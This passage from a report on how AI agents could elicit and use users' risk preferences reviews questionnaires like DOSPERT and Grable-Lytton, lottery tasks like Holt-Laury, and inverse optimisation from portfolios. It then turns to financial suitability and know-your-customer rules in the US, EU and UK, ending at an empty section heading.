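When Blais and Weber gave the scale to 359 adults, 87% of the variation in scores lay within individuals, across the five areas, and 13% between individuals. The 87% overstates how inconsistent people are, and so how far the result conflicts with the German evidence for a common trait, because it includes differences between areas that respondents share. For example, nearly everyone is readier to disagree with a boss than to cheat. With these shared differences removed, the published averages and standard deviations imply that about two thirds of the variation lies within individuals, and that scores in any two areas correlate at about 0.33 on average. A user's answers about sport therefore give an agent some information about her tolerance for financial risk, but not much.

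In a second round, respondents rate how risky each act is. Differences in perceived risk accounted for 59% of the variation within individuals. A user who goes sky-diving but won't buy shares may think shares are more dangerous. Blais and Weber acknowledge that the connection may be inflated because the same people supplied both sets of ratings.

The items within each area agree with one another fairly well in English (0.71 to 0.86 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1) and less well in French (0.57 to 0.82). Validity is more doubtful, because an area can be broader than its items. *DOSPERT+M*, a survey of 344 people that added medical questions, found that attitudes to medical risks correlated poorly with the health and safety score. An agent helping a patient choose a treatment therefore can't rely on her answers about seat belts. *General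 risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* calls scales of this type "pseudo-naturalistic" because they ask how likely people are to do something, not how often they do it.

Academics may use DOSPERT without permission, but Elke U. Weber's *DOSPERT Scale*, the official page, rules out any commercial use, which is a more immediate obstacle for AI companies.

### Financial questionnaires

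Financial advisers and automated investment services need something narrower. In *Financial risk tolerance revisited*, Grable and Lytton (1999) developed a widely used 13-item scale for financial advisers and educators. Riskier answers earn more points, and the total gives the client's risk tolerance. The first question in Rutgers' *Investment Risk Tolerance Quiz*, a public version, asks how your best friend would describe you as a risk taker. Another asks which prize you would choose on a television game show. The options, listed in *Risk Assessment Questionnaire*, an online copy of the scale, are a sure $1,000, a 50% chance at $5,000, a 25% chance at $10,000, or a 5% chance at $100,000.

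These choices do not translate well into ρ. The average winnings are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. A risk-averse person who follows expected utility would never choose the 25% chance, because the 50% chance has the same average and less risk, while anyone who is risk neutral or enjoys risk would choose the chance at $100,000. Under the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, a person with $100,000 of wealth would need a ρ above 66 to take the sure $1,000, yet plenty of sensible people surely would take it. This is Rabin's problem with small stakes again. The total score may still put clients in a useful order, but an agent shouldn't convert it into a value of ρ for managing the client's pension.

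The Grable and Lytton scale has a good record of ranking people by risk tolerance. In *The Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance scale*, Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues examined 160,279 sets of answers from 2007 to 2013. They found an alpha of 0.77 and that people with high scores were more likely to own shares. In *A Test of Traditional and Psychometric Relative Risk Tolerance Measures*, Grable, Lyons and Heo (2019) compared a similar questionnaire with hypothetical gambles over lifetime income, a method popular with economists. They found that the questionnaire gave more insight into how households invest.

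Some items measure other things as well as willingness to take risks. One asks what you would do if you lost your job three weeks before a "once-in-a-lifetime" vacation, with options from cancelling the trip to extending it. Someone with a year's salary in the bank can afford to go whatever her attitude to risk, so her answer partly measures risk capacity. Another item, as listed by the investment firm Raymond James, asks how comfortable you are with shares "in terms of experience", so it also measures knowledge. Regulators have criticised questionnaires for this. The problem matters more when a machine handles the result, because the score doesn't show whether a client is timid, poor or new to investing, and each calls for different advice.

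PreciseFP (2018) offers the scale to advisers as a score from 0 to 100. It tells them to use the answers to start a discussion and to weigh the score alongside the client's objectives, need for risk and capacity for loss. An automated service that chooses a portfolio directly from the score skips the steps meant to catch these confusions.

### Self-reports and behaviour

The German experiment compared one question with one task. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared 39 measures of risk taking in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing the measures. Twenty-two were self-reports of attitude, including the general question and DOSPERT. Nine came from behavioural tasks, most for real money, such as lotteries and a game of pumping up a balloon without bursting it. The other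 eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

On average, the self-reports of attitude correlated at 0.20 with one another, 0.13 with the reported activities and 0.06 with the behavioural tasks. The tasks correlated with one another at only 0.08, so their weak correlation with the self-reports doesn't prove that the self-reports are wrong.

Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, comparable to the general factor in intelligence tests. They found one in the self-reports and the reported activities, but it explained little or none of the variation in the tasks. The general factor accounted for 61% of the variation that their model could explain, which is a different measure from Dohmen and colleagues' 60%. The model could explain 31% of the total variation, so the general factor accounts for about 19% of the variation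 across all 39 measures.

The general factor is narrow but stable. When 109 of the participants came back after six months, their new scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their original ones. The average correlation was 0.68 for the individual self-reports and 0.46 for the tasks.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people, and came to similar conclusions. They estimate reliability, the share of differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Self-reported attitude measures correlated with each other at 0.41 on average, close to the benchmark for measures of the same thing, but their correlations with tasks were around 0.1 or lower. The tasks' low reliability explains little of this gap,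 so more reliable tasks might not close it. Bagaïni and colleagues also point out that few studies have tested how well any of these measures predict outcomes such as investment portfolios or hospital visits.

An agent should therefore trust a questionnaire more than a short game as a guide to the user's lasting attitude toward risk. It has much less reason to expect either to predict a particular decision.

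### What else affects the answers

People may describe themselves too favourably. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish self-deception from deliberate attempts to impress, and think it is unclear whether people will try to impress an AI as they would a human interviewer. The question about the best friend shows how wording can encourage people to flatter themselves. Its options are "A real gambler", "Willing to take risks after completing adequate research", "Cautious" and "A real risk avoider", and few investors will want to deny doing adequate research.

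Self-reports probably reflect more than self-flattery. Frey and colleagues cite work on impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them. For behavioural tasks the figure was about 0.1. They suggest that people answer general questions by recalling episodes from their own lives, which would explain why the answers are stable. Questions about exact episodes are harder to answer. For example, if an AI travel agent asked how early they reached the airport for each of their last ten flights, most people would not remember.

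A scale without stakes also leaves each person to decide what counts as a risk. Dohmen and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs about danger could affect the answers, and they found that people with higher incomes reported more willingness to take risks. A wealthy user may answer 7 because most losses wouldn't hurt her. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) found that people with better numeracy or working memory reported slightly higher risk tolerance, but behavioural tasks showed no such link on average.

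It is harder to rule out the influence of recent events on a user's answers. Kuzniak and Grable note in *Does financial risk tolerance change over time?* that doubts about the stability of clients' risk attitudes go back several decades. High retest correlations don't resolve these doubts, because they measure only whether people keep their places relative to one another. If every client scored two points lower after a market crash, the correlation between the old and new scores would still be perfect, and an agent that relied on the raw scores would move all of them into safer investments just after prices had fallen. Before acting on a lower score, the agent could ask what the user now expects the market to do, in case her expectations have changed but her risk tolerance hasn't.

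### Sorting users into classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that an agent should not measure risk attitudes finely. Lottery questions are demanding, and different versions rank the same people differently. A model fitted closely to such noisy data will predict worse than a cruder one. They would therefore have the agent start with the general question and the five broad classes described earlier, in which an answer of 4 to 6 counts as average. The agent would learn more only within a particular area, such as flights, and would not apply what it learned there to another, such as health.

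Bagaïni and colleagues' figures add to an already strong case for self-reports over lottery questions. Risk-tolerance classes also let a developer publish a track record for each setting, as with an off-the-shelf tool.

But noise in the answers is a poor argument for classes, because a class boundary can magnify a small error. Suppose the general question is as reliable as the average self-report, at 0.61. With a standard deviation of 2.4, a single answer typically misses the user's own long-run average by about 1.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a user whose true average is 5 is put in the wrong class about a third of the time, and one whose true average is 2.5 about half the time. A user who answers 6 today and 7 tomorrow has hardly changed her mind, but she has crossed a class boundary, so the agent would send her to the airport an hour later.

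Statisticians usually correct for this kind of noise by moving each answer part of the way towards the population average, and they move it further when the question is less reliable. With the German average of 4.4, an answer of 7 becomes about 6.0 and an answer of 10 becomes about 7.8. By these estimates, the first user belongs in the average class and nobody belongs in either extreme class, so an agent that arrives six hours early for everyone who answers 0 or 1 is taking their answers too literally.

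How much this matters depends on the decision. Dohmen and colleagues offer a rough conversion from the general question to ρ: for someone with no wealth, an answer of 0 corresponds to about 2.9, and each extra point lowers ρ by 0.381. An answer of 3 then gives 1.76 and an answer of 4 gives 1.38. The gamble over $80,000 and $130,000 from the first section is worth taking only if ρ is below about 1.67, so a single point on the scale would reverse the agent's choice. (For a user who does have wealth, the same answer implies a higher ρ, by an amount that the conversion leaves open.)

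Self-reports would be more useful if the agent asked several questions and repeated them over time. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one, and Frey and colleagues cite evidence that repeated self-reports predict behaviour better than a single one. An agent talks to its user often enough to ask again. If the errors are independent, the average of three answers given on separate occasions has a reliability of about 0.82, compared with 0.61 for a single answer. The agent should also ask about the area in which it will act. Elsewhere in the same paper, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend methods specific to each area, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme that begins from the general question.

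### Demographic defaults

Some users will skip the questions, and an agent could then guess their risk tolerance from what it knows about them. Dohmen and colleagues found that women's answers to the general question were about 0.6 points lower than men's after allowing for age and height, and that being 20 years older lowered the answer by about 0.7 points. Taller people and those with highly educated parents were more willing to take risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the study as finding the opposite about height and parents' education, so a developer who relied on their paper would adjust for these two traits in the wrong direction.

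Even the correct adjustment helps little. Age, sex and height together explained 12% of the variation in answers. An agent that assumes the population average for everyone is off by about 2.4 points, and using all three facts reduces that to about 2.2. Before any adjustment for age or height, men averaged 4.9 and women 4.0. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman gives a bolder answer than a randomly chosen man almost 40% of the time.

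Clatterbuck and colleagues object that defaults based on group averages stereotype people instead of treating them as individuals, and that the resulting errors spread advantages unevenly. Any default will be wrong for many users, and using group averages reduces the typical error by only 0.2 points. That gain is too small to justify denying a bold woman the same starting point as an equally bold man, which a common default would give her, especially when the agent could learn more by asking one question about financial risk.

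## Lottery tasks and recorded choices

Economists generally prefer choices with real consequences to self-descriptions, because people can call themselves bold without risking anything. An agent can observe such choices by offering its user gambles or by reading records of her past decisions about investments, insurance and travel.

### The Holt and Laury price list

A multiple price list is a table of paired options in which the risky one improves row by row. The best-known version is from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). In every row, Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment is the same for both options and rises by ten percentage points per row.

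| Row | Chance of higher payment | Average from A | Average from B | B is better if ρ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
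| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | any value |

In row 1, only someone who strongly enjoys risk would take B, which pays $1.17 less on average. A's average payoff is still 16 cents higher in row 4, but B's is higher from row 5 onwards. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A four times and then B six times. A risk-averse person keeps choosing A for longer, accepting a lower average payoff to avoid the chance of getting only 10 cents. In row 10, B pays $3.85 for certain, so anyone who still picks A has probably misread the table.

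A person with ρ = 0.5 ranks gambles by the average square root of their payments. In row 6, A scores 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.354 and B scores 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.304, so she chooses A. In row 7, the scores are 1.369 and 1.468, so she switches to B after six safe choices. Anyone whose ρ is between about 0.41 and 0.68 would also make six safe choices, so an agent can infer only that interval from the list.

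Holt and Laury gave the list to 212 people at three American universities, mostly students but also some business-school faculty. After a round at the stakes shown, most faced the same ten choices again with payments 20 times as large. Some did this for imaginary money, some for cash, and many for both.

| Stakes | Risk loving (0–3 safe choices) | Risk neutral (4) | Risk averse (5 or more) | Average safe choices |
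|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 8% | 26% | 66% | 5.2 |
| 20 times larger, hypothetical | 15% | 29% | 56% | 4.9 |
| 20 times larger, real | 6% | 13% | 81% | 6.0 |

Of the 93 people who faced the larger stakes with both real and imaginary money, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices, and 7 were less cautious. Smaller groups played for 50 and 90 times the original amounts. Their averages rose to 6.8 and 7.2 safe choices with real money, but only to 5.1 and 5.3 with imaginary money. At the highest stakes, option B paid $346.50 or $9, and 6 of the 18 participants chose it only in the last row.

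The order of the rounds might explain some of this. Holt and Laury acknowledged in a 2005 follow-up with the same main title, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, that nearly everyone had played for small stakes first, then large imaginary ones, then large real ones. But practice alone is an unlikely explanation, because participants who went back to small stakes at the end made about as many safe choices as they had at the start. An agent that asks what its user would do with an imaginary $10,000 should therefore expect a bolder answer than she would give if the money were real.

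### What the list leaves out

If ρ were constant, multiplying every payment by 20 would leave the switching row unchanged. Holt and Laury replaced the constant with a formula in which relative risk aversion rises with the payment x:

relative risk aversion = 0.269 + 0.021 × x^0.731

The formula gives a relative risk aversion of about 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.21 at $180, and it fits the laboratory data well. At $10,000 it gives about 18, which is far too cautious for nearly anyone, so an agent can't use the trend from laboratory prizes to make decisions about a pension.

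All these figures are also calculated as if the prize were everything the person owned. Including the person's savings brings back Rabin's problem with small bets. For a user with $100,000, a single safe choice in row 5 then implies a ρ of about 10,000.

*The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) notes another objection, that the list can fail to separate the shape of a person's utility curve from the way she weights probabilities. Suppose a user values every dollar equally but follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². She prefers B to A only when the chance of the higher payment exceeds 67%, so she makes six safe choices and looks like someone with a ρ of about 0.5. An agent that trusted this reading would accept the first section's gamble over $80,000 and $130,000, but she would refuse it, because it is worth $92,500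 to her and she would keep $100,000 by declining.

### Investment tasks and lottery pairs

In the investment task, which Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters introduced in 1997, the participant receives a sum of money and makes a single choice about how much of it to put in a risky asset. For example, she might have $100 and an asset that is equally likely to return two and a half times what she invests or nothing. Under the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, she would invest about $8 if her ρ is 2, $17 if it is 1, and $33 if it is 0.5. The task is quick and easy to explain, but people who are risk neutral and people who enjoy risk both invest the full $100, so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

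Researchers can instead show a person dozens of pairs of lotteries with varied prizes and probabilities, and ask her to choose one from each pair. They then find the ρ that makes her choices most likely. Since nobody chooses with perfect consistency, researchers usually model the chance of choosing a lottery as rising smoothly with its advantage in expected utility, and estimate the amount of error along with ρ. Because the probabilities vary separately from the prizes, a long enough series can also distinguish a curved utility function from unusual weighting of probabilities, which the ten-row list can't do. But an agent using this method would have to ask many artificial questions of a user who only wanted to book a flight.

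### The same person in different tasks

If these tasks all measured the same risk attitude, an agent could use any of them. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues tested this in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017) with the 1,507 adults from Basel and Berlin described in the previous section. They compared six tasks, including Holt and Laury's list, a longer set of price lists, lottery pairs that adapted to earlier answers, and the balloon game. One randomly chosen task counted for money, and participants could at most double their starting bonus of €10 or 15 Swiss francs or lose all of it.

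Every participant was risk averse in the balloon game, compared with 76% on Holt and Laury's list and 21% in a card game where each card turned over could bring a gain or end the round with a loss. Across all six tasks, 13% of people stayed on the same side of risk neutrality, compared with 9% when participants were randomly shuffled within each task. People's rankings relative to one another also differed between tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, and the highest was between the two kinds of price list.

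Pedroni and colleagues also tried a richer model, in which losses and gains could have different weights. The median participant weighted a loss 1.36 times as heavily as an equal gain in the price lists, 1.64 times as heavily in the adaptive lotteries, and only 0.43 times as heavily in the card game. They conclude that people may construct their preferences during the task instead of revealing ones they already had.

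A common reply is that the tasks are noisy, and noise makes related measures look unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

*How serious is the measurement error problem in risk aversion tasks* estimates that noise makes up about half the variation in four common tasks, based on 16 datasets in which people repeated a task in one session. This implies a reliability of about 0.5, so two tasks that measured the same thing would correlate at only about 0.5. Correcting the Swiss and German results for this noise would raise the highest correlation from 0.34 to 0.68, but the lowest only from 0.06 to 0.12.

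Bokern and colleagues made a similar correction with better data. They had 4,282 Dutch adults complete four incentivised tasks and used repeated measurements to remove errors that the repetitions didn't share. The correlations between tasks rose from 0.20–0.45 to 0.30–0.88, while those between tasks and self-reports rose much less, from 0.09–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. Noise therefore explains a good part of the disagreement among similar tasks, but rather little of the disagreement between tasks and self-reports. Bagaïni and colleagues give noise an even smaller role, attributing to it less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

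Random noise should mostly cancel out in an average, so it also can't explain why whole groups are more cautious in one task than in another. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave four tasks to 198 students in Innsbruck and estimated an average ρ for each task. The averages ranged from 0.39, for a menu of six gambles, to 0.84, for choices between a gamble and a sure amount. On average, a student's choices in both tasks of a pair were compatible with a single ρ for 2.8 of the 6 possible pairs, compared with 1.3 for simulated people who chose at random.

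Holzmeister and Stefan also asked the students, after each task, how risky their decision had been. Students gave higher ratings to the tasks in which they had taken more risk, so they seem to have known when they were taking more risk. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that it's a mistake to call such choices inconsistent. Their evidence makes carelessness a poor explanation, but a student who knows she took more risk in one task hasn't said that she would want an agent to do the same.

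The agent should use a task that resembles the decision it will make. Bokern and colleagues cite a British survey in which two price lists with different stakes correlated at 0.67, much higher than the usual correlation between price lists and other tasks. If a user will be choosing between insurance policies, the agent should offer her choices between small certain costs and rare large losses, and it shouldn't assume that the result applies to her decisions about shares.

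### Portfolios, insurance and bookings

Even the corrected task results predict little about what people do with their own money. Bokern and colleagues linked their participants to Dutch government records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment, and added survey answers about following health advice during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each self-report question was related to at least six of the seven behaviours they examined, but no lottery task was related to more than three. With measurement error removed, a person one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks was 11 percentage points more likely to own investments. Dohmen and colleagues found a link of about the same strength in Germany.

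An agent with access to a user's accounts could skip the lottery tasks and learn from the user's recorded choices, which involve real stakes and take none of the user's time. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (Yu, Wang and Dong, 2020) lists portfolios, insurance deductibles, auctions and television game shows among the sources economists have used to estimate risk preferences.

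A record of insurance choices can badly mislead an agent about its user's risk tolerance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays herself. Suppose a user with $100,000 pays an extra $100 a year to lower her deductible from $1,000 to $500, and the chance of a claim is 5%. She is paying $100 to save $25 on average. If she knows the odds and cares only about final wealth, her ρ must be at least about 200, and an agent that believed this would never let her own shares. But if she thinks the chance of a claim is 20% or more, she could be risk neutral. She might also have chosen the lower deductible because she couldn't find $1,000 at short notice, or because the insurer had preselected it.

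Travel bookings have the same weakness. A user who always buys refundable tickets may have an employer who pays for them, and one who reaches the airport three hours early may depend on the only morning bus.

### The identification problem

Economists call this an identification problem: several explanations fit the same behaviour, and more of the same data won't separate them. Consider a user who holds only cash. In a standard approximation, an investor who can choose between cash and shares puts this fraction of her money in shares:

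share of money in shares = expected extra return ÷ (ρ × variance of return)

If shares return 5 percentage points more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04), someone with a ρ of 2.5 holds half her money in shares, and someone with a ρ of 50 still holds 2.5%. No finite ρ would lead her to hold no shares at all. Disappointment aversion could, but if each year brings an even chance of gaining 25% or losing 15% relative to cash, β would have to exceed about 0.67, more than five times the median that Kim and colleagues estimated. For most users who hold only cash, something besides risk aversion and disappointment aversion is probably involved.

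| Why she holds only cash | Evidence that would support it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| She is cautious | She keeps to cash after seeing the odds, with money to spare | Leave the money in cash |
| She is misinformed | She forecasts that shares will return no more than cash | Correct the figures and ask again |
| She is short of money | A large bill is due, or her income is uncertain | Keep the cash for now and ask again later |
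| She is inattentive | Wages have piled up since she opened the account | Ask, because she never made a decision |

The portfolio contains none of the evidence in the middle column. Watching the portfolio for longer wouldn't help much, because the formula divides the extra return a user expects from shares by her caution, ρ. A user with a ρ of 5 who expects an extra 5% from shares holds a quarter of her money in them, and so does a user with a ρ of 2.5 who expects an extra 2.5%. The agent could tell these two users apart with one question about what they expect shares to return.

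### Recovering a risk parameter from behaviour

Inverse optimisation starts from a decision and works out which preferences would have made it the best one available. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a review of the field, gives investors' risk preferences as one of its uses. The method first needs a model of how the person decides. Yu and colleagues use the mean-variance model, in which an investor picks the portfolio x that minimises:

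½xᵀQx − r·cᵀx

Here x lists the fraction of money in each asset, c lists the assets' expected returns, and Q describes how much the returns vary and move together. The first term penalises risk and the second rewards return. The investor's risk tolerance is r, so a higher r means a riskier portfolio.

With cash and a single fund of shares, c is the fund's expected return above cash and Q is its variance V. The best holding then satisfies Vx = rc, so r = Vx ÷ c. Under the figures above, a user with half her money in shares has r = 0.04 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4, which corresponds to a ρ of 2.5. If she expected an extra return of only 2.5%, her r is 0.8 and her ρ is 1.25. An agent that assumes she expected the market's average return will then judge her to be twice as cautious as she is.

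The agent learns even less from extreme portfolios. If a user holds only cash, the method returns an r of exactly 0, whatever her reason for holding it. If she has everything in shares and can't borrow to buy more, any r of 0.8 or above fits equally well.

Yu and colleagues expect risk tolerance to change over time, so their program updates r whenever it sees a new portfolio. It looks for a value close to the previous estimate that also brings the model's best portfolio close to the one the investor holds, and it gives later portfolios gradually less influence. When they generated portfolios from known values of r and used the method to recover those values, the error was below one part in a billion. This shows that the calculation works if investors follow the model, but not that they do follow it. The human data they used were ten years of mutual-fund holdings, which professional managers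 choose.

The method also assumes expected returns are known. Twenty years of prices with a standard deviation of 20% a year give an estimate of the average return that is accurate only to within about 4.5 percentage points either way, which is nearly as large as the 5-point advantage of shares. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) describes the financial research as sparse and says most of it leaves out changing preferences, market shocks and rigorous statistical guarantees.

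Inverse reinforcement learning does the same for a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning trains a program to earn as much reward as possible, and the inverse method infers from someone's actions what reward she was pursuing. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) applies it to an automated adviser that sometimes asks the investor to choose a portfolio herself. Each choice implies one value of risk aversion, but the investor makes mistakes, so the adviser averages over many choices. If the estimate from a single choice is typically off by 1, the average from 25 independent choices is off by about 0.2.

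Averaging works only if the mistakes cancel out. Alsabah and colleagues assume that the investor is right on average and that the adviser knows both how much her mistakes vary and how the market behaves. They say the analysis extends to investors who consistently misjudge their own risk preference. But the adviser can't tell from the choices alone how large a constant error is, because an investor who always acts one point too cautiously makes the same choices as one who really is a point more cautious.

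Their model also gives the investor a separate risk aversion for each state of the market, because people tend to take more risk after prices rise. This makes the model more realistic, but it also means the adviser would treat an investor's panic sales as her true preference in a falling market.

### When the user would not want the agent to copy her

A habit can be stable even if the person doesn't want to continue it. Bagaïni and colleagues found that smoking had the highest reliability of the risky behaviours whose records they examined, at 0.91. They point out that such records reflect addiction and opportunity as well as appetite for risk.

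In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether people want a machine to behave as they do. Fifteen students drove a simulated route and, at a later session, rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of events so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving. The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also thought that the style they preferred was theirs, though the style they took for their own correlated little with how they had actually driven.

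*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) studied steering on country roads in a more realistic simulator with a moving platform. Ten of the 42 German drivers stopped because of motion sickness. The other 32 tried four styles, one of which imitated their own, and on the whole preferred a more passive one. The study did not confirm that people prefer a car that drives as they do. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites an earlier study in which aggressive drivers favoured defensive cars even more strongly than other people did, and proposes starting from the user's own style and letting the car drive more or less aggressively.

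These are small studies in which nobody could crash, and part of the preference may concern comfort, since a passenger can't anticipate braking as a driver can. But in all of them, a recording of someone's driving was a poor guide to how she wanted a car to drive her. Tesla's plan to fit its system to drivers' personal preferences would therefore need more than such recordings. Asking a user whether the car should drive as she does wouldn't be enough either, because she may say yes while believing she drives more gently than she does. It would be better to ask her to choose between concrete alternatives, such as two ways of joining a busy motorway, without labelling either as hers.

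It is less clear whether the same gap exists for money. An investor who trades boldly for herself might want her agent to be more careful, but she isn't a passenger in the same sense, since she bears the same losses whoever makes the trades.

Regret is an unreliable signal too, because it depends on how things turned out. Matt gets to the airport two hours later than Pat, which saves him 80 hours over 40 flights, but if he misses one flight he will regret it that day. An agent that responded by sending him to the airport as early as Pat would change a policy he may still prefer. It should ask him before the next trip whether he wants to arrive earlier, and mention both the missed flight and the hours saved.

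The first section's investor, who said she could sit through a market fall but sold everything in the last one, is a harder case. What she did after the sale is better evidence of her risk tolerance than her answer or the sale alone. If she bought back at higher prices within a few months, the sale was probably a lapse, and she might welcome an advance agreement that the agent will wait a week before acting on any order to sell everything. If she stayed in cash and was still glad of it after the market recovered, the agent should treat the sale as a sign of how much risk she can stand and start her with fewer shares next time.

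## Suitability and know-your-customer rules

Financial advisers also have to work out how much risk another person should take, and securities law regulates how they do it. Suitability is the legal duty to recommend only investments that fit the client's circumstances, aims and risk tolerance. Advisers often call the fact-finding behind it "know your customer", but the phrase also refers to the identity checks that financial firms use to prevent money laundering.

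### Two meanings of "know your customer"

A bank or crypto exchange that asks a new customer for her passport is checking her identity to prevent crime. It confirms her name, date of birth and address, checks sanctions lists, and watches for signs of money laundering. It can do all this without learning whether she could afford to lose her savings.

Brokers also use "know your customer" to mean knowing enough about a customer to serve her properly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States, and its rule *2090. Know Your Customer* requires a firm to use reasonable diligence to learn the "essential facts" about every customer. These are the facts the firm needs to service the account, follow any special instructions, understand the authority of each person who acts for the customer, and obey the law. The legal news service JD Supra points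 out that this duty begins with the relationship and doesn't depend on a recommendation. The list doesn't include risk tolerance, which is covered by the suitability rules that apply only to some of a firm's services.

### Which rules apply in 2026

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer's investment profile. The profile includes the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, and risk tolerance. The broker must also have reason to think that the product suits at least some investors and that a series of trades isn't excessive as a whole.

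Since June 2020, however, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, a stricter rule from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The newer rule covers recommendations to people who use them mainly for personal, family or household purposes, according to eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, an online copy of the text current to August 2026. It lists the same profile facts, but the broker must also act in the customer's best interest and may not put its own interest first. Rule 2111 therefore now matters mostly for institutions, and an AI developer who wants to learn what brokers owe private investors needs Regulation Best Interest instead.

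Investment advisers, including most automated services (robo-advisers), owe their clients a fiduciary duty under a separate law. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations treats the results for private investors as substantially similar under the two standards.

Article 25 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires firms that give advice or manage portfolios to obtain three kinds of information: the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses), and objectives (including risk tolerance). The United Kingdom kept these requirements when it left the EU. *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, the British government's copy of the detailed EU regulation, lists risk tolerance and the financial ability to bear risk as separate criteria, and the Financial Conduct Authority's conduct rules contain the same test.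 Since April 2026, British firms may also offer "targeted support", in which they suggest a product to a group of people in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person.

American guidance separates risk tolerance from risk capacity less clearly. FINRA defines risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns, which covers both, as some questionnaire items do.

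What a firm must find out depends on the service it provides:

| Service | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an investment | Full profile | Full suitability assessment |
| Managing the client's money | Full profile, kept up to date | Full suitability assessment |
| Carrying out an order the client chose | No suitability duty | For complex products, a check of the client's knowledge and experience; for simple ones, only a notice that the firm makes no check |

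For orders that clients choose themselves, neither system requires the broker to ask about risk tolerance.

### One client's file

Suppose a client has $100,000 in savings and needs $90,000 of it in 18 months to buy a house. She rates her willingness to take risks at 9 out of 10, writes that she would not sell during a 50% fall, and asks for the aggressive portfolio from Schwab's figures, with 80% in stocks.

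ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) instruct European firms to avoid having clients assess their own risk tolerance. A firm should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether she is comfortable with risk. It could also show her figures for a falling portfolio and ask how she would react.

The research on questionnaires supports only part of this. Self-assessment is a poor way to measure knowledge or income, because the firm can check those against facts. It has no such facts for risk tolerance, and Frey and colleagues found that general self-reports were among the more stable measures. ESMA's replacement is also a self-report. It asks about an imaginary loss, and Holt and Laury found that people take more risks when the money is imaginary. The better argument for ESMA's question is that clients answer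 in percentages, which the adviser can compare directly with the loss they can afford. This client accepts a loss of 50% but can afford only 10%.

The adviser can then check her request against the largest losses in Schwab's figures:

| Portfolio | Largest loss | $100,000 falls to | Shortfall on the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.0% | $86,000 | $4,000 |
| Moderate | 32.3% | $67,700 | $22,300 |
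| Aggressive | 44.4% | $55,600 | $34,400 |

All three portfolios are within her stated tolerance but beyond her capacity. MiFID II requires a recommendation to fit both, so the lower of the two is the limit. ESMA also expects firms to ensure that a client can bear any possible losses, which rules out even the conservative portfolio. The adviser could recommend keeping $90,000 in an insured deposit and investing up to $10,000 in shares, based on her tolerance. Even if the shares became worthless, she could still buy the house.

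If she had millions but could not stand a 5% fall, her tolerance would set the limit instead. Capacity therefore doesn't always outrank tolerance, and an agent shouldn't treat a large bank balance as permission to take risks.

The American rules don't rank the facts in a profile either. Rule 2111 bars a firm from recommending an investment unless it reasonably believes the customer can financially meet the commitment. Regulation Best Interest has no such separate clause, but her profile includes her financial needs and short horizon, and a broker would struggle to explain how a portfolio that could cost her the house was in her best interest.

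### Missing and contradictory information

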